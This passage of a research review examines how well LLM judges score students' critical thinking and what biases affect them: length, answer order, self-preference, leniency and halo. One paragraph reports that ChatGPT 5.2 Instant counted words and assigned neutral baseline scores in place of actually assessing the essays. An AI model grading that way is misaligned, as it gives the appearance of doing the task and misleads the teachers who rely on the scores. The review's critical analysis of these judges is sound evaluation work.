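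No rubric in these studies directly measures whether people's confidence fits the evidence, although that is half of what critical thinking means here. MASA's self-confidence dimension can even reward overconfidence, because the Arbiter's prompt adds points for persisting in a rational judgement when challenged, and a model could easily mistake stubbornness for this. Lena's "probably helps a bit" might get no points on that dimension, although it is the best-calibrated thing she wrote.

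Newer models have mostly been tested on related qualities. GPT-5.2 coded cognitive presence and engagement, and Gemma 4 scored political debate, while the full results for critical thinking itself come from GPT-4o. A current model might well agree better with MASA's three experts, and this would be easy to test because the transcripts and ratings already exist. It would be harder, but more useful, to test whether the experts' ratings or the model's scores predict how the same 70 people handle a doubtful claim outside an interview.

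## Agreement with human raters on critical thinking in written arguments

An essay is simpler to grade than a conversation in one respect, because it has a single author and the judge does not have to separate the student's reasoning from a chatbot's. Researchers have also used finer rubrics for essays than for conversations. A student may get separate scores for weighing evidence, handling counterarguments and drawing conclusions, so the results can show which parts of critical thinking a model grades well.

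Good agreement on essays would not show that the same model can grade a chat. A finished essay leaves out most of the changes of mind that a conversation records. Essays also usually contain several paragraphs of argument, while Lena wrote two replies. A model that finds counterarguments in paragraphs might miss the one in "only one school though". Teachers also tell students to include opposing views in essays, so a counterargument there may reflect that instruction, whereas Lena questioned the chatbot without being told to.

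### Six subskills in school essays

In a study by Peczuh and colleagues, graduate students scored 500 argumentative essays by American students in grades 6 to 12 on six subskills. The five levels ran from "Not Applicable", when the subskill was absent, through "Emerging" in the middle to "Exemplifying" at the top. The researchers prompted GPT-5 with the rubric and fine-tuned two much smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B and ModernBERT, on essays the humans had scored. Overall, Krippendorff's alpha with the human scores was 0.487 for GPT-5 without scored examples, 0.542 for GPT-5 with three examples per level, 0.541 for ModernBERT and 0.606 for Llama.

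Before scoring essays on their own, the human coders had to reach an alpha of 0.6 with one another, which is lower than the usual threshold of 0.8. Llama was the only model to reach 0.6, but the comparison favors it because the human coders had to meet the threshold on each subskill separately, while Llama's 0.606 pools all six. As in the CLARA study of group discussions, a judge can raise a pooled alpha by giving lower scores on the dimensions where students generally do worse.

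We can estimate that credit from the published counts of each level. A judge that gave every essay the most common level for each subskill, without reading any of them, would match the human score 53% of the time, with an overall alpha of about 0.44. GPT-5 without examples matched 54% of the time, with an alpha of 0.487. Nobody had told GPT-5 which levels were common, so this doesn't mean that it ignored the essays. But the overall figures are poor evidence that a judge can tell a strong essay from a weak one, and the results for each subskill are more useful.

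| Subskill scored by Peczuh and colleagues | Alpha among the first four coders | Essays at the most common level | Llama, exact match | Llama, alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthesising multiple sources | 1.00 | 57% | 78% | 0.740 |
| Evaluating evidence strength | 0.68 | 73% | 77% | 0.234 |
| Using counterarguments | 0.70 | 46% | 47% | 0.315 |
| Using facts and opinions | 0.57 | 34% | 49% | 0.555 |
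| Drawing conclusions | 0.75 | 60% | 61% | 0.382 |
| Avoiding logical fallacies | 0.79 | 46% | 50% | 0.411 |

Llama met the threshold on only one subskill, synthesising sources. This was also the easiest subskill to judge, because the judge only had to count citations for most essays. Citing no source and citing one source are the two lowest levels, and 91% of the essays fell into them.

Evaluating the strength of evidence is much closer to critical thinking, and it's where Lena's question about other changes at the school would count. Llama gave nearly every essay the middle level, which is for essays that link evidence to a conclusion without evaluating it. As a result, its exact-match rate looks good at 77%, but its alpha is very low. Only 16 of the 500 essays scored above the middle level, or about three in each test set of 100, which is too few to conclude that models can't recognise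 good evaluation of evidence.

High scores were rare on all six subskills, with the human coders giving the top level in only 59 of 3,000 cases overall. A model can't learn much about excellent reasoning from so few examples, and its results on these essays don't show how it would grade a class of strong students.

Llama also agreed poorly with the human scores where the levels were more evenly spread. On counterarguments, it matched the human score 47% of the time, about as often as always answering "Not Applicable" would. The levels here differ only slightly. For example, a vague remark that others may disagree scores lower than a specific opposing view.

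The middle level for logical fallacies is for essays that contain fallacies and evidence in about equal amounts. One essay on the US Electoral College gave concrete facts about the number of electors and how the rules affect campaigning. Llama gave more weight to the writer's complaints about fairness than to these facts and scored the essay a level too low. On an essay about exploring Venus, Llama was influenced by the number of citations, missed contradictions in the conclusion, and gave a score one level too high. Some of Llama's errors may be due to missing instructions, because the human coders had definitions of particular fallacies that Llama didn't.

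The human scores have weaknesses too. The first coders' alphas come from only ten essays, so a perfect 1.00 means less than it seems to. After training, only one person scored each essay. The coders also lacked the source texts that some students had used, and often couldn't tell whether a statement was a fact or an opinion.

### Prompting, fine-tuning and new subskills

Llama was trained on about 350 scored essays, while GPT-5 was given at most a few examples per level in its prompt. With that much training data, a small model can match human scores better than a far larger one that only has a prompt. The small model can also run on a school's own computers, which helps with privacy. Scoring the 500 essays using GPT-5 with examples cost about $40.

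Some of Llama's advantage may come from learning how common each level is. GPT-5 could not learn this from its prompt, which had equal numbers of examples per level. Peczuh and colleagues report results by subskill only for Llama, so it is unclear which model was better at distinguishing stronger essays from weaker ones. If Llama did learn that good evaluation of evidence is rare, it could underrate essays from a class where good evaluation is common.

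Removing the level descriptions from Llama's input lowered its alpha only from 0.606 to 0.599. The model had already learned from the scored essays what the coders rewarded. A school that rewrites its rubric would therefore probably have to retrain such a model, since changing the prompt might have little effect.

The rubric descriptions mattered much more when Llama scored subskills it had not been trained on. The six subskills belong to three broader skills, two to each. Peczuh and colleagues trained Llama on two of the skills and tested it on the third. Its overall alpha was 0.422 with the descriptions and close to zero without them. Asking Llama to justify each score improved agreement on these new subskills, although it had slightly reduced agreement on familiar ones. GPT-5 with only a prompt still did better than Llama on the new subskills. A school adding a new dimension to its rubric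 might reasonably start by prompting a large model, but neither approach reached an alpha of 0.6.

*When Rubrics Change* (2026) addresses the same problem by first having GPT-4.1 label each essay's reasoning and argument structure and support each label with a quotation or paraphrase. A scoring system could, in principle, reuse these labels when the rubric changes.

More examples don't always help. Peczuh and colleagues found that giving GPT-5 one, three or five per level made little difference. They picked the examples at random, though, and carefully chosen near misses, which helped Mistral score the Texas lessons, might have helped GPT-5 more. In *Beyond Holistic Scores* (2026), which tested small open models on argumentative essays by 13-year-olds, using more than one example per level often led to malformed output and much worse scoring.

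### A checklist for online reasoning

Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues (2026) tested much narrower criteria in *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles*. University students in Germany searched the web and wrote short answers to practical questions. One question asked for arguments for and against using personalised nudges to save energy, and another asked about breathing problems on Mount Everest. Two to five trained raters scored each of the 631 answers. Most criteria were yes-or-no questions, such as whether the answer reached a clear conclusion or named a particular treatment. To keep the students' data private, the researchers used only open-weight models, which can be run locally. They tested 15 models in 523 configurations of model and prompt, counted separately for each task.

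On 90 of the 103 criteria, at least one configuration passed the alternative annotator test, which checks whether a judge could replace one of the human raters. Eight of the 103 are total scores calculated from the other 95.

Baumartz and colleagues chose the best configuration for each criterion on the same answers they used to test it, and they don't describe a separate set held back for a final check. This inflates the result. If 50 configurations each had an independent 5% chance of passing by luck, at least one would pass 92% of the time. Luck alone can't explain the result, because 42% of the combinations they tested passed. But a school has to pick a configuration before it knows which one will do best.

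They rightly call these best-case results. They also tested whether Krippendorff's alpha for the group of raters fell when a model replaced one of them. For 91 criteria, at least one configuration avoided a fall, but only 14.6% of all the combinations did. The best configuration also varied, though Llama 3.3 70B came top most often. For economics, the best prompts tended to include a transcript of the raters' training meeting, while for medicine they tended to cover one criterion at a time. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) also found that agreement depended on the model, prompt and institution. The obvious next step is to choose configurations using half of the answers and test them on the other half.

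A model could also replace a human more easily when the humans disagreed. Human agreement was at least tentatively acceptable on 32 of 72 criteria in medicine and only 5 of 31 in economics. The human alpha was 0.035 on whether the answers about nudging reached a clear conclusion. Replacing one rater with GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, raised it to 0.471. This is weak evidence that the model was right, because one rater seems to have understood the criterion differently from the others, and any replacement that agreed with the remaining raters would have raised alpha. Human alpha was below 0.2 on 12 of the 103 criteria, and Omar and colleagues advise against using their replacement test below that level.

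The criteria also cover only part of critical thinking. The project behind the data divides online reasoning into finding sources, judging their reliability and reasoning from them, and these criteria are for the third. Baumartz and colleagues left out two criteria about sources because the models would have needed web access. Most of the remaining criteria are medical, and many check whether the student named a diagnosis, symptom or treatment. A student who knows a lot of medicine could meet these without much critical thinking. The result for 90 criteria is therefore better evidence that models can check answers for specific content than that they can grade reasoning.

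### Narrow criteria and broad levels

To decide whether an essay contains fallacies and evidence in equal amounts, a judge has to find the fallacies, find the evidence, decide how much each item matters and compare the two. A judge that gets each of four such judgements right 90% of the time will get all four right only 66% of the time if the errors are independent. Some errors may cancel out, but a yes-or-no question about one feature avoids most of them. Such a question is also easier for human raters, so the scores used to check the model are likely to be better too.

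*Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) compared an LLM's grading of essays with a human's. Nearly 400 American adults played city council members deciding whether to accept a company's offer to deal with water contamination it had caused, in return for an end to lawsuits. They read seven documents of varying relevance and trustworthiness and explained their decision in an essay. An LLM checked each essay for every argument on a list, compiled by earlier researchers, of valid arguments that the documents support. One of the study's authors did the same for 100 participants. The LLM and the author agreed 94.7% of the time, with an average kappa of 0.76. For scores based on counts, such as the number of references to documents, the intraclass correlation was between 0.70 and 0.82.

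That is strong agreement for a critical thinking task, although only one person supplied the human scores. The agreement depends on a fixed set of documents, from which someone can list the valid arguments in advance. Nobody could have written such a list for Lena's chat, because nobody knew what the chatbot would tell her.

Counting arguments can also give an essay that lists eight valid arguments without weighing them a higher score than one that explains why two of them settle the matter. The same study measures one-sided thinking by the difference between the number of arguments for and against the offer. Someone who gives six good arguments against the offer and one in favour therefore scores as one-sided, even if the documents justify rejecting it.

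Raters can disagree on yes-or-no questions too. For the answers about breathing problems, the human raters' alpha was 0.85 or higher on four of the seven yes-or-no criteria in one group about treatments. On another yes-or-no question, whether an economics answer contained coherent economic argumentation, alpha was only 0.17 to 0.36 on the three tasks that used the criterion. Agreement seems to depend more on whether raters can point to a specific feature of the text than on how many levels the scale has. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) supports this. Humans and models agreed best on tasks where the rubric relied on objective cues, and overall they agreed best on a scale from 0 to 5, which has more levels than Peczuh and colleagues' rubric.

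Comparisons between scales also need care, because fewer options make it easier to agree by chance. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) used LLM judges to grade research reports written by AI systems. The judges' macro F1 score (F1 averaged over the labels) was 0.72 to 0.76 with two labels and 0.53 to 0.57 with three. If the labels were equally common, random guessing would score 0.5 with two labels and 0.33 with three, which would account for much of the difference. The researchers instead take the difference as evidence that partial credit adds ambiguity.

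Human and AI raters both have difficulty with a criterion that combines several questions. An article published by AACSB on scoring critical thinking reports the weakest agreement, among faculty and between faculty and AI, on a criterion that covered assumptions, biases, other perspectives and ethical considerations together. The article is sponsored content written by employees of Peregrine Global Services, which sells the assessment. Still, the finding doesn't favour the product, and it is plausible because a student may identify an assumption and ignore ethics, and the rubric leaves raters to decide how much each should count.

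Rewriting a rubric may make models agree more with one another without making them agree more with human raters. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) tested a procedure for clarifying rubrics on three sets of texts. On SummEval, a collection of news summaries, the procedure raised agreement among LLM judges but did not detectably change their agreement with expert ratings. So a school that splits a broad criterion into narrow ones still needs to compare the new scores with human ratings.

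### When only the averages agree

Adewumi and colleagues used six broad dimensions, and their results show that an agreement figure can mean little. Each of 35 master's students at a Swedish university had a chatbot argue for a thesis, such as that humans are born with an innate capacity for language, and then wrote a counterargument. A teacher, who also co-authored the study, scored every text, as did two fellow students. Agreement with the teacher, reported as AC2, was 0.33 for five of the six models and 0.17 for LLaMA 4 Maverick, compared with 1 and 0.83 for the two sets of student scores. Adewumi and colleagues conclude that the AI scores generally align with the human ones. Taken at face value, their figures show that the students' scores were far closer to the teacher's than any model's were.

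The figures probably don't measure agreement on individual texts. They are all multiples of one sixth, and there are six dimensions. If we round each rater's average score on each dimension to a whole number and calculate the share that match the teacher's, we get seven of the eight reported figures exactly. The exception is LLaMA 4, whose average of 4.486 for references would have to be rounded up instead of down. An AC2 of 1 would then mean that the student reviewers gave the class about the same average scores as the teacher, which they could have done while disagreeing about every text.

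Some of the models may not have distinguished between the texts on logic, the dimension most closely tied to critical thinking. Both versions of ChatGPT 5.2 averaged exactly 4 for logic across the 35 texts, and ChatGPT 5.1 averaged exactly 3, most likely because each model gave every text the same score. Both versions of ChatGPT 5.2 would still have counted as matching the teacher, whose average for logic was 4.3.

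The comments from ChatGPT 5.2 Instant support this explanation. According to them, it had counted words, looked for publication years or links, and given the other dimensions neutral baseline scores because deeper judgement would require a human reader. Adewumi and colleagues had given ChatGPT all the texts in one zip file and asked for a spreadsheet of scores, which may have encouraged the shortcut. ChatGPT might have done much better with one text at a time.

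Gemini 3 and DeepSeek V3.1 did respond to individual texts. One counterargument cited no sources. For references, the teacher and Gemini gave it 1, LLaMA 4 gave it 4, and DeepSeek gave it 0, which is not on the scale. Gemini also marked the same text down for being too short, although the teacher counted 317 words and the minimum was 300. So a model can get even a very narrow criterion wrong, and a simple program would count words better. Adewumi and colleagues have released their data, so other researchers could calculate how well each model agreed with the teacher on individual texts.

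### Different reasons for the same score

ChatGPT's comments revealed a shortcut that its scores alone might not have shown. *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters* (Hua, Jiao and Song, 2025) compared such explanations more systematically. Seven models, all since superseded, scored emails that 30 American college students wrote in Chinese. The rubric covered language and how fully students completed the task, so the study is evidence about judges in general rather than about critical thinking.

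GPT-4o's scores had a weighted kappa of 0.86 with one certified rater and 0.90 with another, about the same as the 0.87 between the two raters. Hua and colleagues also compared the written explanations for the scores. They converted each explanation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then calculated the cosine similarity between the lists, which has a maximum of 1. Only the first rater's explanations were available. When a model gave the same score as this rater, the average similarity of their explanations was 0.45 for GPT-4o and 0.60 for OpenAI's o1, although o1's scores agreed less with the rater's overall, with a weighted kappa of 0.66.

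In Hua and colleagues' results, the average similarity between explanations was higher for six of the seven models when the scores differed by one point than when they matched, although the researchers conclude the opposite. Most of the differences are small, and one of the six averages comes from a single email, so there may be no real relationship in either direction.

Cosine similarity is also a crude way to compare reasons. "The evidence comes from one school, so the conclusion is weak" and "The evidence comes from one school, but the conclusion is strong" would probably get a high similarity score, although they support opposite verdicts. A sensible explanation also doesn't show how the model arrived at its score. For example, Peczuh and colleagues trained one version of Llama on justifications that GPT-4.1 wrote for levels human coders had already chosen.

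It would be more informative to have people check whether the flaw the model identified is really in the text, and whether the human score depended on it. For the essay on Venus, this check would have shown that Llama was counting citations and had missed the contradictions, which would be useful to know even if its score had been right.

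## Biases that move the score

A judge that counts citations instead of assessing the argument, as Llama did with the essay about Venus, will overrate every essay with many citations and a weak argument. This error is a bias, and averaging many scores doesn't remove it. The most direct way to find a bias is to change a feature that shouldn't matter, such as the length of a reply, and check whether the score changes.

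### Length and polish

Long replies often contain more reasoning than short ones, so a judge that scores them higher on average isn't necessarily biased. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, by Hu, Song and colleagues, therefore splits a judge's preference for an answer into two parts. Desirability covers qualities that don't depend on length, such as correctness and consistency. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which depends on length. Information is a good reason to prefer a chatbot's answer but a weaker sign of critical thinking. Lena's question about other changes at the school shows critical thinking in nine words, while a classmate could fill a paragraph with facts about sleep without questioning anything.

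According to Norman and colleagues, studies from 2023 attributed 20% to 40% of the variation in judges' verdicts to length and style. For their own audit, they collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 models in March and April 2026. On one benchmark, the difference in length between two answers had almost no correlation with the judge's verdict (below 0.011 for every model). They conclude that length is now a much smaller practical concern, at least with the one prompt they tested.

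Two other studies found large length biases in some of the same models. *Judging the Judges* (2026) used pairs of answers in which one was lengthened with filler. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a benchmark for judges in four languages, measured how much more strongly judges favoured longer answers than humans did. The table's columns use different scales, but a positive figure in any column means a preference for length.

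| Model | Correlation with length, Norman and colleagues | Padded answers, *Judging the Judges* | Excess over humans, *PRIMEAPE* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.001 | +0.44 | +9.9 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.003 | +0.40 | not reported here |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.001 | +0.24 | not reported here |
| GPT-4o | 0.003 | −0.04 | not reported here |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.004 | −0.12 | not reported here |
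| GPT-4o-mini | 0.010 | not reported here | +11.3 points |

The audit's correlations are surprisingly low. Most of its judges agreed with humans on more than 80% of the pairs where the humans had a preference, so if the humans leaned towards longer answers at all, the judges' verdicts should correlate with length too. The low correlations may be an artefact of showing each pair in both orders. If the verdicts switched sides but the recorded length difference didn't, the two orders would cancel out and every judge's correlation would be near zero. *Judging the Judges* avoids this problem by mapping each verdict back to the longer answer. Norman and colleagues plan to release their individual verdicts, so other researchers can check. For now, the padding test is better evidence, because padding adds length without adding substance.

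Length bias also seems to persist in judges that assess both images and text. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that rewording an answer to make it longer without changing its meaning affected these judges more than changing the order of the answers did.

Changing the model can help a lot. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 penalised filler but still rewarded more complete answers. A school can run the same test by padding a transcript with sentences that only repeat what the student has already said, then scoring it again. It should also check whether its own instructions reward length. *MAGIC* (Jordan, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that grades practice essays for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test. Its prompt for grading arguments states that length matters and that a well-developed essay has at least three or four paragraphs, so a judge that rewards length there is following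 its instructions.

Polish is harder to test than length, but one case shows how the form of a message can mislead a judge. *EduFair-Bench* (Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues, 2026) used gpt-oss-120b to grade AI tutors in maths, physics and chemistry. One criterion gives credit for asking a specific question that moves the student towards the solution, unless the tutor answers it in the same message. In one chemistry chat, the tutor asks whether the student can recall why a state of matter is called "supercritical", then explains in the same message that it has to do with passing a critical point. The human label was no credit, but the judge gave credit for the question and also for leaving the student something to work out.

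Zhao and colleagues think the judge reacted to the question mark and the words "Can you recall", but they base this on a single worked example. The judge did fairly well overall. On 180 tutor messages, its agreement with the human labels was 0.79 on the two criteria it got wrong in that example and 0.87 to 1.00 on the other three. The annotators had refined their rubric on the same conversations, though, so agreement on new ones may be lower.

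A judge of critical thinking could make the same mistake with a student who writes, "But is that really true? I suppose it is." Stating the rule in the rubric did not prevent the error. Asking a separate yes-or-no question about whether the answer appears in the same message as the question might help. So might letting the judge reason before it answers, which Zhao and colleagues had largely switched off.

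### Order in pairwise comparisons

When a judge compares two chats, their order can decide the result. Given Lena's chat and her classmate's, the judge might pick whichever comes first. Order can't affect a judge that reads only one transcript, as Lena's did.

Norman and colleagues measured position bias by showing each pair in both orders and calculating how far the share of wins for the first position was from 50%. The bias was less than half a percentage point for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. It was 12.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B, so Qwen chose one position about 69% of the time. Newer models weren't always less biased. GPT-5.4, from March 2026, had a bias of 8.3 points, compared with 4.5 for GPT-4o, from 2024.

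This measure can understate the influence of order, because a judge can favour the first answer in some pairs and the second in others. When *PRIMEAPE*'s judges compared how natural two answers sounded, they chose whichever answer came first in 13.2% of comparisons and whichever came second in 8.6%. These partly cancel out in the overall bias, but order still decided more than a fifth of the comparisons. For overall quality, the figures were 16.4% and 5.4%.

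It therefore also helps to count how often the verdict changes when the answers swap places. Earlier studies found rates of 25% to 50%, according to Norman and colleagues. In their own audit, the median was 9% on a benchmark of general chatbot answers and 17% on a harder one with objectively correct answers. GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from 12.7% on the first benchmark to 38% on the second, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were steadier on the harder benchmark. The models were tested with their built-in reasoning switched off, so normal use may give different results.

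Shi and colleagues (2025), in an earlier paper also called *Judging the Judges*, ran more than 150,000 comparisons with 15 judges and found that position bias depends strongly on how much the two answers differ in quality. This suggests that order mainly decides close comparisons, so it would matter most for students who reason about equally well, who are also the hardest to rank correctly.

The usual remedy is to judge each pair in both orders and call it a tie if the verdicts conflict. Norman and colleagues cite earlier work in which swapping the answers to correct for order raised a judge's consistency from roughly 60% to 85%. However, swapping doubles the number of judgments and leaves some pairs undecided. In *PRIMEAPE*, judges on average gave the same verdict in both orders in only 70.3% of comparisons of overall quality, which left about three pairs in ten without a consistent verdict.

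### A model's own text, and text like it

LLM judges may also recognise and favour their own output, according to work from 2024 cited by Norman and colleagues. One plausible reason is that judges favour familiar text, and a model's own writing is close to what it would have predicted.

*When AI Grades AI* (Tech Times, 2026) reports on a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, which found that greater capability does not reduce models' preference for their own writing and can increase it. But a model that writes well could be right to score its own work higher, so the preference is clearly a bias only when the other text is at least as good.

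The 2026 *Judging the Judges* found more mixed results, with judges not consistently favouring text from their own model family. It also points out a common mistake in measuring self-preference. Its first 50 pairs compared Gemini's answers with Claude's. If GPT-4o prefers Claude's answers in those pairs, it is favouring a particular model's text, but this can't be self-preference because GPT-4o wrote neither answer.

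A judge may also favour LLM text in general. Jordan and colleagues asked OpenAI's o4-mini to compare human feedback on essays with feedback from MAGIC, which ran on Google's Gemma 3 12B. Two of the researchers then judged 12 of the pairs on the same five criteria, and a third settled their disagreements. Averaged over the criteria, kappa was 0.578 between the two researchers but only 0.139 between o4-mini and the final human verdict.

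| Criterion for feedback | Kappa, two humans | Kappa, o4-mini and human verdict | o4-mini preferred MAGIC (all essays) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant to the essay | 0.750 | 0.182 | 71% |
| Highlights weaknesses | 0.500 | 0.200 | 80% |
| Highlights strengths | 0.314 | 0.314 | 53% |
| Specific and actionable | 0.800 | 0.000 | 100% |
| Helpful overall | 0.526 | 0.000 | 100% |

Jordan and colleagues conclude that LLMs are biased towards feedback written by LLMs. o4-mini's kappa of 0 on two criteria is weak evidence for this, because kappa is 0 for any judge that always gives the same answer, as o4-mini did on both. The number of pairs in which the humans preferred each source would be much more informative.

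The rest of their results suggest a narrower preference, and o4-mini may simply favour thorough, specific comments more than the researchers did. It preferred feedback from Llama 3.3 70B to human feedback only 42% of the time for helpfulness and 4% for relevance. Jordan and colleagues describe the Llama models' feedback as shorter and less detailed, with occasional formatting errors. Length can't be the whole explanation, though. MAGIC's feedback was longer than the humans', averaging 238 words against 198, but Gemma with a single prompt averaged 181, and o4-mini still judged its feedback more helpful than the humans' 92% of the time.

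These preferences matter more in a chat with an AI than in an essay, because a model has written much of the transcript. Suppose Lena writes "only one school though", and a classmate writes, "While this is a valuable insight, a single-school comparison cannot establish causation." Both make the same point, but a judge that favours LLM-style prose might give the classmate a higher score. It would then reward students for picking up the chatbot's style or pasting in its sentences.

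A model used as both tutor and judge can also make the same mistake in both roles. The tutor may wrongly state that later start times always raise grades, and the judge may then mark Lena down for doubting it, penalising critical thinking when she needs it most. Vantage uses Gemini models for both the teammates and the scoring, and MASA uses GPT-4o for both by default. When a school compares tutors, the same bias could also favour a tutor built on the judge's model.

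Researchers could isolate the effect of style by keeping the student's messages unchanged, having another model reword the tutor's messages without changing their content, and checking whether the student's score changes. Using a judge from a different company is a sensible precaution, especially against shared factual errors, but it may not remove a general preference for LLM prose, since o4-mini and Gemma also come from different companies.

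### Leniency and scores near the middle

LLM judges tend to be generous. Jung, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *How Model Size, Temperature, and Prompt Style Affect LLM-Human Assessment Score Alignment*, showed this in conversations. In their study, 21 medical students in Germany each interviewed four fictional patients. Two raters with medical expertise scored the transcripts on eight aspects of clinical reasoning, from 1 to 5, and gave an average of 3.19. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini then scored the same transcripts with different prompts and temperatures. (Temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's output is.)

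All eight combinations of model, prompt and temperature gave higher average scores than the humans did. GPT-4o averaged about 3.3 to 3.4, and GPT-4o-mini averaged 3.52 to almost 3.9. Telling GPT-4o-mini to act as a clinical expert raised its scores by 0.27, and the higher temperature raised them by 0.26. GPT-4o with a plain prompt and low temperature came closest to the humans, at 3.29, so a larger model and a simpler prompt removed most of the leniency.

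A difference of 0.33 on a five-point scale matters if the students' scores are close together. The reported standard error suggests that the students' average scores had a standard deviation of about 0.25. In that case, a judge that scored every student exactly 0.33 higher than the humans did would have an intraclass correlation (ICC) of only about 0.53 with them. GPT-4o-mini's ICC was below 0.20, so leniency probably explains only part of its poor agreement.

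If a judge is equally lenient with everyone, a school can subtract the average difference. Subtraction doesn't work when the judge is lenient because it misses flaws. In *Comparing Human and LLM Evaluations on AI-Generated Critical Thinking Items*, Kim, Khalil and Shin (2025) had an expert and four OpenAI models rate each part of 18 multiple-choice items for seventh and eighth graders on a three-point scale. For several parts, the expert gave the lowest rating to two of the 18 items (11%). The models almost never gave that rating, and o3-mini gave the answer choices the same rating on all 18 items.

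We can't tell from one expert's ratings alone whether the models were too generous or the expert was too strict. The expert's comments are better evidence because they point to specific flaws, including vague scientific jargon, one-sided cultural assumptions and an answer that appeared word for word in the passage. Anyone can check that last flaw, and an item that has it tests whether students can find a sentence, not whether they can think critically. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4.5-preview, o1-mini and o3-mini, all since superseded. Newer models may catch more of these flaws.

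One remedy is to give more weight to negative verdicts. *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from AICET, a centre for educational technology at the National University of Singapore, describes a test on feedback for 366 faulty Python programs. The system rejected any piece of feedback that at least 4 of 14 judges labelled invalid. This minority veto reduced the maximum error to 2.8%.

A minority veto can work better than a majority vote when each judge misses most bad feedback. Suppose each of the 14 judges catches bad feedback only 25% of the time and wrongly rejects good feedback 4% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority will reject bad feedback about 1% of the time. A veto by at least four judges will reject bad feedback about 48% of the time and good feedback about 0.2% of the time. In practice, judges share many blind spots, so adding more of them helps less than this calculation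 suggests. The veto still fails if no judge notices that the answer is in the passage.

AICET also tested a statistical correction based on human-checked feedback, which reduced the maximum error to 1.2% but required about 200 hours of checking. This kind of correction is more useful for estimating how often a system's feedback is valid overall than for deciding whether a particular student's score is right.

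Judges can also score too cautiously, bunching their scores near the middle of the scale. Gemma 3 12B did this when it graded the GRE essays for MAGIC, while the human scores covered more of the range. GPT-4.1 showed a similar tendency when it rated group discussions in the CLARA study. When the right score is uncertain, a middle score can reduce the expected error. If an essay is equally likely to deserve a 2 or a 6, a score of 4 gives an average squared error of 4, while a score of 2 or 6 gives 8. A cautious judge can therefore agree quite well with human raters and still fail to identify the strongest and weakest students.

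Averaging scores across several dimensions can make the bunching worse, because it pulls uneven scores towards the middle. In a test on only 48 essays, Jordan and colleagues compared the average of MAGIC's five dimension scores with an overall score from another model, which had read the scores and the comments. The overall score agreed better with the human scores for all four models they tested, with a weighted kappa 0.05 to 0.19 higher. Less bunching may be part of the reason, though the extra model could also have given more weight to the dimensions that mattered most to the human raters.

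A school could instead stretch a judge's scores to match the spread of human scores. This would restore the range, but it would also magnify the judge's errors, and students to whom the judge gave the same score would still be tied.

### Halo across dimensions

A halo effect occurs when a grader's overall impression of a reply affects the score on every dimension. A fluent reply might get high scores for evidence, counterarguments and conclusions even if it is strong on only one of them. A six-dimension rubric would then provide little more information than a single overall grade.

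The judge in *EduFair-Bench* made a related error when it credited the self-answered question on two criteria that were meant to capture different things. The same misreading raised both scores. Errors like this make a judge look more consistent across dimensions, as Zhu showed in an experiment with checklists.

Correlations between dimensions can be a misleading measure of halo. Suppose a judge's scores for evidence and counterarguments correlate at 0.8, and a teacher's correlate at 0.4. If each of the teacher's scores has a reliability of 0.6, random error limits her correlation to 0.6, and correcting for that error raises it from 0.4 to about 0.67. If each of the judge's scores has a reliability of 0.95, the same correction raises the judge's correlation only to about 0.84. Most of the apparent difference would be due to the teacher's noisier scores. Even a perfect judge's scores would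 probably correlate, because students who handle evidence well may also be better at counterarguments.

Experiments can show bias more clearly. Researchers can correct the grammar in a reply without changing its argument and check whether the evidence score rises, or remove a counterargument and check whether scores on unrelated dimensions fall.

The most common remedy is to score each dimension separately. MAGIC, which uses a different prompt for each dimension, agreed better with human overall scores than a single prompt did. Weighted kappa rose from 0.680 to 0.813 for Gemma 3 12B, but only from 0.689 to 0.711 for Llama 3.3 70B. These gains could have other causes, such as more detailed instructions, and overall agreement doesn't measure how much halo remained. Each prompt still includes the whole essay, so fluent writing can influence every score even when the prompts don't share results.

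### Language, dialect and student identity

A judge of critical thinking should give the same score to the same reasoning whether the student writes in standard English, a dialect or a second language. Some rubrics, including the one for GRE essays, legitimately score grammar, but a total that includes it will understate how well some second-language writers reason. MAGIC's essays came from both native and second-language writers. Jordan and colleagues call LLMs reliable graders for both groups, but their agreement figures combine the two, so a judge could be accurate for one group and too harsh on the other.

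*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) found that judges' reliability falls sharply in languages with less training data. But the judges in *PRIMEAPE* had a smaller position bias in Hindi (+0.07) and Urdu (+0.11) than in English (+0.21). These results compare whole languages, so they are only indirect evidence of how judges would grade a fifteen-year-old who writes English with some features of her first language.

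*EduFair-Bench* tests for a separate risk, that AI tutors treat students differently. Zhao and colleagues gave five tutors the same questions and the same simulated student, and changed only what the tutor was told about the student's gender, immigration background, first language or family income. They measured each difference on a scale where 0 means neither group got better treatment overall and 1 means one group got better treatment in every pair that differed. They treated 0.10 as large enough to matter in practice.

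The largest average differences were in physics, where information about first language produced a difference of 0.281 for DeepSeek-R1-70B and 0.206 for GPT-5-mini, averaged over the five criteria. These averages ignore the direction of each difference, so chance alone would push them above zero, but some individual results are too large to be due to chance. For DeepSeek, the difference in recognising a student's mistakes in physics was 0.63, with a 95% interval from 0.35 to 0.91. A student's name alone also affected the tutors, mostly in physics.

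Such differences could affect a student's critical thinking score even if the judge is fair. If a tutor explains more and asks less when told that English isn't a student's first language, the student has fewer chances to show her reasoning. The judge would then correctly report weaker evidence in the transcript, and her teacher might wrongly conclude that she is a weaker thinker. The student in these tests was a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, so the effect on real students may be larger or smaller.

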